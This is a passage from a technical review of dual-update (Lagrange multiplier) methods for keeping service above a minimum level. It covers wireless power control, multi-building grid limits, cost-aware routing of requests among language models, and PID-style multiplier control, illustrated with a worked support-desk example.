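where λ* is the optimal multiplier and S² limits the average squared size of the measured gaps. With several floors, the squared difference becomes a sum over all of them. A small step size shrinks the first term but makes the second one slow to fade. If λ₀ is already close to λ*, the second term hardly matters and the operator can afford small steps.

They therefore train another graph neural network to predict a good starting λ for each user, a method they call dual variable regression. The target is the average λ from the stored runs. The input is the rate each user would get if everyone transmitted at full power, because users who do badly then tend to need a high λ. The network predicts λ only once, at the start, and the ordinary update adjusts it after that.

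The main test used networks of 100 users with a minimum of 1 bit per second per hertz, and compared five methods:

| Method | λ in training | λ at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Full proposal | From actual runs | Predicted |
| Without prediction | From actual runs | Zero |
| 2022 algorithm | Uniform | Zero |
| ITLinQ | None | None |
| Full power | None | None |

Uslu and colleagues judged the methods by the 1st and 5th percentiles of user rates, which 99% and 95% of users exceed. All three state-augmented methods far outperformed the two fixed rules on both measures and eventually came close to meeting every user's minimum, with a small loss in total rate. Predicting the starting λ roughly halved the time the two percentiles took to come within 5–10% of the minimum. The 2022 algorithm also improved the percentiles, but more gradually and with a noticeable drop in the total rate.

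The updates were still needed even with a good starting value. Continued updating significantly outperformed three policies frozen from a completed run: fixing λ at the run's single best value, fixing λ at its average, and fixing each transmitter's power at its average. This is because updating lets two neighbours whose signals interfere take turns, each transmitting at high power while the other is quiet, so that both stay above the minimum on average. If each transmits at its average power all the time, they interfere with each other constantly.

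The trained policies also worked on layouts that were not used in training. Policies trained on 100 users worked well on networks of up to 400 users, as long as the number of users per square kilometre stayed the same. At a constant density, each user has about as many close neighbours as before, so this tests a larger version of the same problem more than a change in demand.

### Many agents under one shared limit

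The wireless policy needs the whole network's multipliers in one place. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies many agents that must respect a joint limit but can communicate only with their neighbours. The agents are buildings with solar panels and batteries, and the joint limit is a ceiling on average electricity use from the grid. The multiplier for this limit, λ, rises when use exceeds the ceiling. Each building can postpone some of its demand but must meet all of it in the long run, and this service requirement has its own local multiplier.

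Each building keeps its own copy of λ and updates it in two moves:

1. Raise the copy if the building used more than an equal share of the limit, and lower it if the building used less.
2. Shift the copy part of the way towards the average of the neighbours' copies.

The second move, called consensus, was essential. In the main test, seven buildings formed two loosely connected groups, each with one building that needed twice as much electricity as the others. The joint limit was 27% of peak demand. With consensus, the copies of λ converged and the buildings met both the grid limit and their own demand. Without it, each building tried to stay within an equal share, which the two large ones could not do. The large buildings' copies of λ climbed to the cap of 15, and total grid use stayed under the limit only because the buildings postponed demand indefinitely, a failure that an operator could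 not have detected from grid use alone.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained 414 policies, each with a different fixed pair of values for the shared and local multipliers. Only seven kept grid use within the limit without letting postponed demand grow. Unlike the monitoring problem, this task does have fixed multipliers that work, but a developer would have to search extensively to find them and repeat the search if conditions changed.

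Over ten paired runs, the costs of consensus, which has no central controller, differed by less than 0.1% on average from those of a single λ updated from perfect knowledge of total use. Both versions used about 5% less than the limit, so the comparison does not show how well they would agree if the limit were tighter. The method also ran with 1,000 buildings, and running time grew in proportion to their number. Training took 27 minutes regardless of the number of buildings, because one policy per type of building served every size of system.

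This scale depends on the strong assumption that no agent's actions affect another agent's situation. Several support desks with separate staff and one company-wide floor would satisfy it, but desks that share a full handler would not, because upgrades at one desk use up places that another may need.

The theory for the joint limit also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with λ, so that buildings with nearly equal copies of λ act in nearly the same way. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that neural networks naturally satisfy this assumption. The ideal support-desk policy violates it, because if two desks have λ at 7.9 and 8.1, one upgrades nobody and the other upgrades everybody. The proofs also don't cover the local multiplier, which protects service, although it behaved well in the experiments.

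### When λ leaves the range used in training

A trained network is reliable only for inputs like those in its training, and λ is one of those inputs. Uslu and colleagues therefore require the values of λ drawn in training to adequately cover those that the update produces in use. The extra loss in the 2022 theorem depends on the network's error averaged over the values drawn in training, so it doesn't include errors at values that training never covered.

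Drawing λ from actual runs helps with this, but those runs use the training demand, and a shift in demand can move λ outside the range they covered. At the support desk, λ ranges from 7.2 to 9.6 before the mix shift and from 7.2 to 12.9 after it, although the correct value is still 8. Training on values from 0 to 10 would have covered the old range but missed the values above 10 that appear after the shift.

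Capping λ at the highest value used in training, as a precaution, can leave average service below the floor. Suppose the desk caps λ at 10. After the shift, an hour without upgrades should raise λ from 7.3 to 12.4, but the cap holds it at 10. Three hours of upgrades bring it back to 7.3, and the next hour has none. The desk now upgrades in three hours out of four instead of 17 out of 20, and average service settles at 0.88. The cap has erased part of the recorded shortfall, so the desk never makes it up. A cap is safe only if it is well above any value that λ would reach while the floor is still attainable.

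If the minimum service level cannot be met, λ keeps rising and eventually leaves any range. In the grid experiments, no solution existed when the limit was 20% of peak demand, and postponed demand kept growing even with consensus.

### When the system no longer responds as it did in training

The theorem requires a policy that maximises the Lagrangian in the environment where it is running. At the desk, the policy still meets this requirement after a change in the mix of requests, because the best way to handle a hard request at a given λ does not depend on how many others there are, but other changes violate the requirement.

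Some mismatches are harmless. If the full handler's success rate on hard requests falls from 90% to 80%, upgrading becomes worthwhile at λ = 10 instead of 8, but the trained policy still switches at 8. The update compensates by keeping λ above 8 for 75% of hours, and the desk meets the floor at the lowest possible cost. The outdated switching point adds no cost here because the desk has only one kind of upgrade. With two kinds, it might choose the worse one first and spend more than necessary for the same service.

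A load shift can keep service below the floor even when the floor is attainable. Suppose 4,000 requests an hour arrive with the usual mix, and customers who find the full handler busy wait and then give up. Upgrading 480 of the 800 hard requests would give exactly 0.90 and fit within the 500 places. But the policy trained at 1,000 requests an hour, when the full handler never filled up, and it can only upgrade all the hard requests or none. With λ above 8 it upgrades all 800, 300 customers give up, and service is 0.8725. λ keeps rising because service is below the floor, but the policy is already upgrading everyone, so service stays at 0.8725 indefinitely. The frozen 60% policy would have met the floor because it would have upgraded only 480.

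This failure begins at about 3,200 requests an hour, below the 4,170 at which the full handler runs out of places for the upgrades the floor requires. Between those loads, an adaptive policy trained without congestion does worse than one that does not adapt.

In a milder case from the wireless experiments, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues moved trained policies to larger networks in two ways. When the area grew along with the number of users, the policies did almost as well as ones trained at the larger size. When the area stayed the same, so that users were closer together and interfered more, the policies still did well but matched them less closely.

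The developer can address this by training the policy on the conditions that change the system's response and giving it the information it needs to recognise them. For the desk, that means training at high loads as well as normal ones, with the number of free places at the full handler as an input. The policy could then learn to send a hard request to the cheap handler when no place is free. At 4,000 requests an hour, this would give 0.9025 in the hours with upgrades and let the update hold the average at 0.90. The developer still has to foresee that the full handler can fill up, but does not have to predict when that will happen or what λ should then be.

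## Tracking the service deficit request by request in language-model routing

A state-augmented policy must be trained over a range of λ values because its actions can change the situations it faces later. Actions have little such effect when a company routes questions among several language models, because it chooses a model for each request separately and sending one question to a small model doesn't change the next question. The operator therefore doesn't need to train a policy to respond to λ. It needs only an estimate of how likely each model is to satisfy the user, which a router (the program that assigns requests to models) can weigh against cost with simple arithmetic.

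In tests of MESS+, a router that Woisetschläger and colleagues designed for service contracts, a model with 70 billion parameters used about 24 times as much energy as one with 1 billion. The larger model satisfied 74% of requests on average, and the smaller one 58%. The support desk faces the same choice between its two handlers.

### The virtual queue and the rule that uses it

A virtual queue is a running count of accumulated shortfall. After each request the router updates it by

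Q ← max(0, Q + α − s)

where α is the target share of satisfied users, and s is 1 if this user was satisfied and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.90, a dissatisfied user adds 0.9 to the queue and a satisfied one removes 0.1, so it takes nine satisfied users to make up for one dissatisfied one. Nobody actually waits in this queue, hence "virtual".

*Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks* (2009) explains the purpose of the device, which is to turn a condition on a long-run average into the problem of keeping a queue stable. If the queue starts at zero, adding up its updates over T requests gives

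average service ≥ α − Q/T

where Q is the queue after the last request. If the queue stays bounded, or just grows more slowly than the number of requests, the shortfall fades away.

To keep it bounded at low cost, the router follows the drift-plus-penalty rule. For each request it picks the model with the smallest

V × cost − Q × predicted satisfaction

where V is a positive constant that the operator sets. The "drift" is the change in half the squared queue, and the "penalty" is V times the cost. Squaring the update shows that

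drift ≤ ½ + Q(α − s)

and the rule picks the model that makes the right-hand side plus the penalty as small as possible, given the predictions. The terms ½ and Qα drop out because they are the same for every model.

Dividing the rule by V gives cost − (Q/V) × predicted satisfaction, so Q/V is the multiplier λ. Updating the queue after every request is therefore a dual update with step size 1/V.

### What the constant V does

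*A neural drift-plus-penalty algorithm for network power allocation and routing* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which the theoretical limit on the queue grows in proportion to V while the limit on excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/V. A large V therefore saves money but lets a larger shortfall build up before the system corrects it.

At the support desk, upgrading a hard request is worthwhile when λ is above 8, so the rule is to upgrade when Q is above 8V. The table gives the results at the usual mix, assuming the desk knows the satisfaction rates.

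| V | Queue at which upgrades begin | Requests before the first upgrade period | Long-run service | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 267 | About 4,400 | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 8 | About 130 | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | Until the first dissatisfied customer | 0.91 | 1.57 |

The first row has the same step size as the desk's hourly update with η = 30, and it also starts with more than four hours without upgrades. With V = 1, the desk begins upgrading within about eight minutes. The queue then hovers around 8, and upgrades switch on and off many times an hour. This makes service much steadier. The number of satisfied customers in an hour typically varies by about two either side of 900, compared with about nine from chance alone under the frozen 60% policy.

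With V = 0.05, the desk overspends on surplus service that it cannot use. A single dissatisfied customer triggers upgrades, and the queue soon falls back to zero. Because the queue cannot go below zero, any further good service goes uncounted.

### MESS+ learns satisfaction as it goes

The desk's satisfaction rates are given. A real router has to estimate them, and the estimate should depend on the content of the request. MESS+ uses a small language model, which stays fixed, to read the request, and on top of it a classifier that predicts for each candidate model whether the user will be satisfied. The classifier starts untrained and learns while the service runs:

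1. With probability c/t^¼, where t counts requests so far and c is a constant, the router explores. It sends the request to every model, records which answers satisfy the user, trains the classifier on the result, and returns the largest model's answer.
2. Otherwise, it predicts satisfaction for every model and applies the drift-plus-penalty rule.
3. It updates the queue with the satisfaction actually observed.

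With c at 0.1, the value in the main tests, the router explores on 1% of requests by the 10,000th and 0.3% by the millionth. Exploring less often as the classifier improves limits the cost of asking every model.

The guarantee on service concerns the expected shortfall. After T requests it is at most

max(αψ, VΔ/β)/T + 1/√T

Here ψ is the number of requests the classifier needs before it becomes accurate, Δ is the cost gap between the most expensive and the cheapest model, and β is how close a model's predicted satisfaction must be to the best prediction for the model to count as reliable. The last term alone is 0.032 after 1,000 requests and 0.01 after 10,000. An operator who wanted this formula to guarantee 0.90 after 10,000 requests would have to set a target above 0.91.

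A second theorem gives an upper bound on the excess cost. One part of the bound shrinks as requests accumulate, and another shrinks as V grows. The third depends on the lowest error the classifier can reach, so it remains however long the router runs.

Woisetschläger and colleagues tested MESS+ on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks with three Llama models, of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They counted each correct answer as a satisfied user. Each benchmark had its own minimum satisfaction rate, averaging 66%, and they tuned the competing routers to meet these minimums as cheaply as they could.

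| Method | Average energy (megajoules) | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| MESS+ | 1.08 | 68.4% |
| Random choice using known average success rates | 1.28 | 67.5% |
| RouteLLM | 2.04 | 71.2% |
| RouterDC | 2.11 | 73.2% |
| Always the 8-billion model | 0.54 | 68.2% |
| Always the 70-billion model | 2.91 | 73.7% |

The reported twofold saving is relative to RouteLLM and RouterDC, two routers trained in advance without a service floor. Both overshot the floor by sending most requests to the largest model. RouteLLM was also at a disadvantage because it can choose between only two models, here the smallest and the largest. MESS+ used about 16% less energy than random choice.

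Sending every request to the 8-billion-parameter model met the floor on seven of the eight benchmarks and used less energy than MESS+ on each of them. MESS+ used part of the extra energy to learn which model would be good enough, since it wasn't told in advance. On the eighth benchmark, LogiQA, the 8-billion-parameter model satisfied only 29% of requests against a floor of 40%, while MESS+ reached 41%. An operator who already has a single adequate model for a stable stream of requests may save nothing by routing. Routing is more useful when the adequate model is unknown or may change.

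### SLARouter and missing feedback

MESS+ updates its queue after every request, and when exploring it also needs a verdict on every model's answer. Users of commercial chatbots seldom give one. Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees*, note that fewer than 5% of requests may receive any response from the user, and that this response covers only the model that answered. Their router, SLARouter, keeps the queue and the drift-plus-penalty rule and changes how it handles feedback:

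- When exploring, it sends the request to a single model chosen at random. If the user responds, it trains the classifier on that response alone and leaves its predictions for other models out of the calculation.
- When the user gives no feedback, it updates the queue with the classifier's prediction for the chosen model in place of the real outcome.

The second change keeps the queue moving but weakens the guarantee. The limit on the expected shortfall now includes a term proportional to

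(1 − φ) × F

where φ is the share of requests that receive feedback and F is the classifier's lowest achievable error. This term does not shrink with time. Suppose the support desk hears from 20% of its customers, and for the rest its predictions are three points too high. The queue then settles where recorded service is 0.90, while true service is 0.876. (This assumes that customers who respond are typical, and unhappy ones often respond more.) The theory also requires at least one model to beat the floor by more than this permanent error, a stronger condition than strict feasibility.

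The tests used eleven benchmarks, four Qwen 3.5 models and feedback on 20% of requests. The average floor was 70%. CARROT and Causal LLM Routing, two rival methods, use classifiers trained in advance, and their energy figures include that training.

| Router | Average energy (megajoules) | Average satisfaction | Floors met out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLARouter | 0.59 | 70.7% | 11 |
| MESS+ | 0.59 | 68.7% | 5 |
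| CARROT | 0.74 | 71.6% | 11 |
| Causal LLM Routing | 1.31 | 71.8% | 11 |

MESS+ did worst on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it satisfied 74% of requests when the minimum was 83%. Woisetschläger and colleagues attribute its failures to a queue that stalls when feedback is missing. The two competing methods met every minimum, but only after being tuned separately for each benchmark.

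SLARouter's results were close to the floor and uneven. On ACPBench, a set of planning tasks, it averaged 65.1% against a floor of 65%, with a reported spread of 2.6 points, so some runs probably fell below the floor. On nine of the eleven benchmarks, sending every request to one well-chosen model would again have met the floor with less energy.

An operator can replace some of the missing feedback with verdicts from another language model. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the benchmark's marking on 94% of answers for ACPBench and 88% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Violations dropped sharply once the classifier had feedback on about 90 requests from ACPBench and 35 from GPQA. These tasks have answer keys, so it is unclear how well such a judge would predict whether a person was satisfied with an answer to an open question.

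SLARouter can also set V automatically. It divides the largest queue the operator will tolerate by the observed cost gap between the cheapest and most expensive models, then multiplies the result by a constant. This used 3% less energy than the best fixed V on ACPBench and 5% less on GPQA, with the same satisfaction. The operator still has to choose the maximum queue and the constant.

### A guarantee about the count itself

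Both guarantees so far concern expected service, so a router can satisfy them and still miss its target in a particular month. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) sets a stricter requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the router must satisfy at least a share 1 − ε of T requests. For the support desk, ε would be 0.10, and a δ of 0.05 would allow it to miss the floor in one period out of twenty.

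Their router learns the preferences of a particular user. It assumes that a fixed formula links the features of a request and a model to the probability that the user will be satisfied, and it estimates the unknown weights in the formula from feedback. To each estimate it adds a bonus, which is larger for models it has rarely tried on similar requests. The bonus makes it try uncertain models without a separate exploration step. It then picks the model with the smallest cost minus λ times this optimistic estimate, and updates

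λ ← max(0, λ + η(1 − ε + ρ − Y))

where Y is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 otherwise. This λ is the virtual queue scaled by η, apart from the safety buffer ρ, which raises the target slightly above the floor. Adding up the updates shows why the buffer is necessary:

number satisfied ≥ (1 − ε)T + ρT − λ/η

with λ taken after the last request. Without the buffer, a router that ends the period with a positive λ may have missed the floor, and if λ never had to stop at zero along the way, it certainly has. The support desk with V = 1 shows the effect. Its queue starts at zero and ends the first 1,000 requests near 8, so it satisfies about 892 customers instead of 900. It misses by less than a percentage point, but it does so almost every time. A buffer of 0.01 would raise the count to about 902, at an extra cost of about 0.08 per request.

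Anjarlekar and colleagues make η and ρ both proportional to 1/√T. The number of satisfied users that the buffer adds and the amount it has to cover, λ/η, then both grow with √T, so a large enough constant in ρ ensures that the buffer covers λ/η. The buffer shrinks as the period gets longer, so its cost per request also falls.

The argument works only if λ stays bounded. This requires a fallback model that the router can pick for any request and that satisfies users at a known rate ν above 1 − ε. When λ is high, the router picks another model over the fallback only if it looks about as good or better, so service recovers and λ falls. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the limit on λ is roughly 6 divided by the fallback's margin over the 1 − ε floor. The limit on excess cost also grows as that margin shrinks.

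The main simulated comparison used 1,000 trials of 1,000 requests each, with δ at 0.05 and a range of floors. The router met the floor in close to the required 95% of trials. A router that learned the user's preferences but had no floor did not meet this requirement, and neither did one that controlled only expected satisfaction. A third, modelled loosely on SLARouter, cost more because it ignored the content of requests, which the published SLARouter takes into account.

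Another test removed parts of the method while requiring the router to meet a floor of 0.80 with 95% probability. The full method met the floor in almost every trial. Without the queue, or with the queue but no buffer, the router was cheaper but met the floor in almost no trials.

These simulations support the design more than they support the theorem. With δ at 0.05, the theorem's formula gives a buffer of 0.47 for 1,000 requests, which would raise a floor of 0.80 to an impossible target of 1.27. The theorem applies only to sufficiently long periods, and 1,000 requests is too few. The researchers instead set a buffer of about 0.047 by hand and multiplied the exploration bonus by 0.005. At the support desk, the best policy beats the floor by only 0.04, and the theorem's buffer would fit within that margin only if the period covered at least about 137,000 requests, or nearly six days.

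The test with real language models was small, using 100 queries from WildBench, a collection of questions from real users. Five models answered the queries, and another model scored the answers on six qualities, such as correctness and clarity. A fixed formula then turned the scores into simulated satisfaction. As the floor was lowered, the router sent more queries to the cheapest model, Qwen3.8-27B. This is a sensible response to the floor, but no person judged whether the answers were satisfactory.

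In another simulation, three users with different preferences sent the same requests. A router with a separate preference model and queue for each user cost less than one that pooled the users, and both met the minimum service level.

### What each guarantee assumes about incoming requests

The Q/T limit on the shortfall follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any sequence of requests as long as the queue records true outcomes. A change in the mix of requests can therefore cause a lasting shortfall only if it makes the queue keep growing. The three papers rely on different conditions to prevent this growth and on further conditions to limit cost.

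| Router | Conditions for the service guarantee | Further conditions for the cost guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MESS+ | After some number of requests, every model with a prediction close to the best one satisfies users with probability above the target | Requests and costs come independently from one distribution |
| SLARouter | Requests come independently from one distribution, feedback arrives at a constant rate, and prediction error is small relative to the best model's margin over the target | None of importance |
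| Chance-constrained router | The user's preferences stay fixed, and the fallback has the same known satisfaction rate on every request | Requests come independently from one distribution |

MESS+ has the most room to adapt when the mix of requests changes. If the share of hard requests at the support desk doubles to 40% and the predictions remain accurate, the handlers predicted to do best still satisfy 93% of customers overall, so the queue brings service back to 90%, as the hourly update did.

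A growing queue may not restore service when the shift brings requests that the classifier misjudges. Suppose 100 of the 800 apparently simple requests each hour are now hard, but the classifier predicts 95% satisfaction from either handler. The predicted gain from upgrading them is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a larger queue. The desk upgrades only the 200 hard requests it recognises, so service stays at 0.885 and the queue grows without changing any decision. Upgrading the other 100 as well would raise service to 0.935.

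Only exploration can correct the classifier, and it may be rare by the time demand shifts. After a million requests, or about six weeks at the desk, MESS+ explores three times an hour, which includes one of the new requests about every three hours. SLARouter would explore equally often, but with a 20% response rate it would get feedback on one of the new requests about every 16 hours. An operator who expects such shifts could set a minimum exploration rate, but would have to pay for the extra exploration.

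SLARouter's guarantee does not cover changes in the mix of requests, because its analysis assumes that all requests come from a single distribution. The paper presents adaptation to changing workloads as a requirement for the router, but the workload does not change partway through any of the main tests. Woisetschläger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in production can come in bursts and that one user's requests may be related, but they leave both problems to future work.

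The chance-constrained router's guarantee does not cover a change in the mix of requests either. Anjarlekar and colleagues draw requests independently from one distribution and leave changing preferences to future work. Their proof of the service guarantee does not appear to use that independence, so the guarantee might still hold under a changed mix if the user's preferences stayed fixed and the fallback did equally well on every kind of request. The support desk does not meet the last condition. Its full handler satisfies 95% of simple requests but 90% of hard ones, so the handler's overall rate falls as the mix gets harder, and during a run of hard requests it has no margin over the floor. The researchers name a fallback with varying quality as another open problem.

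### Prices on serving capacity

None of these three routers limits how many requests a model can take at once. If load rises and the best model is full, the router sends it still more requests as the queue grows, as happened with the adaptive policy at the support desk. A second set of prices, on capacity, can prevent this.

Chen, Ye and Zhou (2026), in *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving*, study a router that assigns requests to graphics processors running a language model. Each processor works on a limited number of requests at once, and each request takes up memory that grows as the answer gets longer. The router puts a price on every processor's request slots and memory at each future moment. Economists call these shadow prices, because each one is the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. For every waiting request and processor the router calculates

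margin = reward for serving the request now − price of the capacity it would use

and it admits the requests with the largest positive margins first, as long as they fit. The reward combines speed and throughput with weights that the operator chooses. Solving for the exact prices at each step would be too slow, so the router starts from the previous prices and adjusts them slightly using a sample of past requests. This takes one or two milliseconds, compared with 10–30 milliseconds for a processor to generate the next piece of each answer.

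Chen and colleagues tested a load shift in a simulator with four processors. Halfway through the run, the arrival rate rose by half, from a level the system could handle to one well above its capacity. They did not tell the router when this would happen or what the new rate would be. The router monitored recent arrivals, and when it detected a significant rise, it discarded its older data and re-estimated the prices. Users waited on average 45% less time for a complete answer than when the system assigned requests to processors in rotation. Two common rules that favour less busy processors improved on rotation by less than 2%. The router achieved its 45% reduction even though its estimates of answer length were off by up to 20%.

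The results measure only speed, not answer quality. The method also has no minimum service level. It can reward each request that starts within a time limit, but the operator sets the size of the reward by hand, and a size suited to one level of demand may be wrong for another.

An operator could combine both prices. At the support desk, upgrading a hard request would then be worthwhile when

0.5λ > 4 + μ

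where μ is the price of a place at the full handler. At 4,000 requests an hour, the desk would upgrade hard requests until the places ran out and send the rest to the cheap handler, as a policy trained to recognise a full handler would, and service would stay just above 0.90. The limit on places is enough to achieve this, since all hard requests at the desk gain equally from an upgrade. If some gained more than others, μ would reserve the places for those.

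The capacity price, μ, also helps diagnose a missed floor. Chen and colleagues point out that each resource's price stays near zero under light load and rises when that resource is short. At 5,000 requests an hour the desk can reach only 0.89, and λ rises indefinitely. If μ rises too, the full handler has run out of places, and the operator needs more capacity or a lower floor. If μ stays at zero while λ rises, places are still free, and the fault is more likely in the predictions that decide who gets them.

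## How fast the multiplier reacts and what can be guaranteed under changing demand

When demand or costs change, the value of λ that just meets the floor may change. If it does, service stays off target until the dual update moves λ to the new value. How many customers receive too little service in the meantime depends on how far λ has to move and on the step size η.

### A limit on the total shortfall

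Adding up the dual updates over any run of hours, as for the virtual queue, gives

total shortfall ≤ (λ at the end − λ at the start)/η

This is an inequality because the stop at zero can only raise λ. The total shortfall is the sum of the hourly gaps, c minus service, so hours above the floor count as negative. At 1,000 requests an hour, a total of 0.1 means 100 too few satisfied customers. Like the queue's limit, the bound holds however demand changes, as long as the measurements are right.

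Suppose the support desk updates λ hourly with η = 10 and chooses handlers as a router does, by comparing current costs with λ times the expected gain in satisfaction. λ is 8 when the full handler becomes more expensive, raising the extra cost of an upgrade from 4 to 6. Upgrading is now worthwhile only when 0.5λ exceeds 6, so λ must be above 12. The desk stops upgrading, service drops to 0.84, and λ climbs by 0.6 an hour. It takes about seven hours to pass 12, and the accumulated shortfall by then is about 0.4, or 400 customers.

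With η = 30, the delay would be three hours. The request-by-request queue with V = 1 would change by the same amount in about 67 requests, or four minutes, but would satisfy about four fewer customers.

### A surge that leaves λ too high

λ can also climb when climbing does no good. Suppose 5,000 requests an hour arrive for 100 hours, with the usual mix, so that the best possible service is 0.89. Every hour falls short by 0.01, so λ rises by 0.1 an hour, from 8 to 18.

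When the load returns to 1,000, the desk keeps upgrading every hard request until λ is back at 8. Service is 0.94 and λ falls by 0.4 an hour, so this takes 25 hours. Over that time the desk pays 1.80 per request instead of 1.48, or about 8,000 more. Control engineers call this kind of overshoot "windup". Changing η would shorten neither this period nor the desk's 20-hour cycle after a mix shift.

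If the floor applies to the average over a month, the extra service helps by bringing the average back up. But the hourly update gives every hour the same weight, however many people called. The surge left the desk 5,000 satisfied customers short, and the 25 hours of extra service make up only 1,000 of them. A virtual queue, which counts requests, would keep the extra service going for 125 hours, enough to make up the whole shortfall. Either way, the extra service goes to later callers, so people who called during the surge benefit only if they call again.

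A period with few hard requests causes the opposite problem. If only 5% of requests are hard over a long weekend, the cheap handler alone satisfies 92% of customers, and λ falls from 8 to zero in about 36 hours. When the usual mix returns, service stays at 0.84 for 14 hours while λ climbs back. The average including the weekend still meets the floor, but more than 800 customers get worse service because of the earlier surplus. Keeping λ from falling below 7 would cut the delay to two hours and add no cost during the weekend, since the desk upgrades nobody until λ passes 8.

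### Caps, leaks and resets

Three changes to the update reduce windup after the surge, and each gives something up.

| Change to the update | λ when the surge ends | Hours of extra service afterwards | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 25 | Overspending |
| Cap at 12 | 12 | 10 | Fails if the floor needs λ above 12 |
| Leak of 1% an hour | 9.3 | 3 | Average service settles at 0.892 |
| Reset to 8 after the surge | 8 | None to speak of | Erases the recorded shortfall |

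A cap of 12 would be too low if the cost of an upgrade also rose to 6, because λ would stop at 12 and service would stay at 0.84. Strict feasibility gives a safer cap, equal to the range of possible costs divided by the margin over the floor. At the desk this is 4/0.04 = 100, which is too high to prevent the windup.

A leak removes a fraction θ of λ at every update. In the form that Leith and Iosifidis (2022), in *Penalised FTRL With Time-Varying Constraints*, describe, the rule becomes

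λ ← max(0, (1 − θ)λ + η(c − measured service))

With θ = 0.01, λ approaches 10 during the surge instead of climbing without limit. But in ordinary weeks, λ stays near 8 only if service falls short of the target by an average of 0.008, which offsets the leak. Raising the target to 0.908 would bring average service back to 0.90, but λ would then reach 14 in the surge and take 15 hours to come down. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) uses a similar remedy in training, replacing the running total of past gaps with a weighted average. The paper explains that the total grows rapidly when a limit is tight and the initial policy is relatively unsafe.

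A reset works well only if the operator picks the right moment and the right value. Resetting λ to zero would put the desk at 0.84 for 14 hours, and a reset to zero every morning would limit the daily average to about 0.87. The operator could instead freeze λ whenever the full handler has no free places, but this also leaves the surge out of the record. If λ stays high while places are free, however, that may be a reason to hand over to a fallback policy.

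### Step size and damping

A larger η shortens the delay after a price rise but makes λ more sensitive to chance errors in the measured rate. If the desk surveys 100 customers an hour, the measured rate is typically off by three percentage points. An error of that size moves λ by 0.3 an hour when η is 10, and by 3 when η is 100. Large swings can also push λ beyond the values the policy learned to handle in training. Theorem 1's bound on lost reward also grows with η.

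A further problem arises when the policy responds to λ gradually, for example because it is still learning. Let g be the shortfall and λ* the level of λ at which g would stay constant. In a simplified model, g falls at the rate a(λ − λ*), where a is a positive constant, and λ rises at the rate ηg. Combining the two gives

g″ = −aηg

which is the equation of a pendulum without friction. When the shortfall reaches zero, λ is at its highest, so the policy overshoots, and the swings continue indefinitely. After a sudden shortfall of g₀, λ swings by g₀√(η/a) to either side of λ*. A larger step size therefore makes these swings wider as well as faster.

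Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the dual update is what engineers call integral control, because λ depends only on the accumulated error. They added two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule. For a service floor it reads

λ = max(0, K_P × current gap + K_I × accumulated gap + K_D × latest fall in service)

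The K_P term responds to the current gap and disappears once the gap closes. In the pendulum equation it adds −aK_P g′, which acts as friction. The K_D term responds when service falls, even before service reaches the floor, and does not respond when service rises. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the ordinary dual update with η = K_I.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots that had to reach goals while limiting their contact with hazards. With the ordinary update, hazard contacts oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. Raising K_I reduced and eventually removed the oscillations, but it made λ swing between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of K_I while keeping rewards high, and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

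Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary updates, even after considerable tuning. On one task, in which a simulated car drives to a goal, PID had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its runs had costs of 83 or more, against 64 or more for ordinary updates. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used four simulated navigation tasks. The ordinary update oscillated, but it matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. PID could reduce the oscillation but needed careful tuning and did not consistently perform better. All three studies adjusted λ while the policy was still training, so they are weak evidence about a deployed service whose policy is already trained.

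At the support desk, PID would change the timing of the shortfall more than its size. With K_I = 10 and K_P = 30, service stays at 0.84 for about three hours instead of seven after the price rise. It then alternates between 0.84 and 0.94, averaging 0.89 for a little over a day. The total shortfall is still about 400 customers, because the accumulated term still has to rise by 4.

Another idea from Stooke and colleagues would remove this delay. If all rewards become ten times larger, so does the right λ. They therefore rescaled the penalty to keep it in proportion to the reward, and training went almost identically whether they multiplied or divided rewards by ten. The desk could express λ as a multiple of the current cost of an upgrade. Upgrading would then be worthwhile whenever the multiple exceeded 2, whether an upgrade cost 4 or 6, so the price rise would not interrupt service.

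### When measured service is wrong

If the measured rate is too high, the update misses part of the shortfall, and the bound becomes

true shortfall ≤ (rise in λ)/η + sum of the errors

Random errors mostly cancel. With 100 customers surveyed an hour, the errors typically add up to about 0.3 over 100 hours, or 300 customers out of 100,000. A constant overestimate of one percentage point adds up to 1,000 customers over the same period and keeps growing.

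A larger error can move λ in the wrong direction. Suppose true service drops to 0.88, but dissatisfied customers are slow to return the survey and the early replies give an estimate of 0.93. With η = 10, the update lowers λ by 0.3 when it should raise it by 0.2. The desk's true gaps are only a few points wide, so an error of a few points is enough to reverse the update. This is most likely just after a shift, when a survey or classifier that suited the old users is applied to new ones.

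PID rules are more sensitive to such errors because the proportional term passes each hour's error directly into λ, and the derivative term depends on the difference between two noisy readings. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms for this reason.

### Whether a later surplus can cancel a shortfall

So far the desk has known its satisfaction rates. Researchers have also studied algorithms that must learn such rates while they change. What these algorithms guarantee depends on how one counts violations of the floor:

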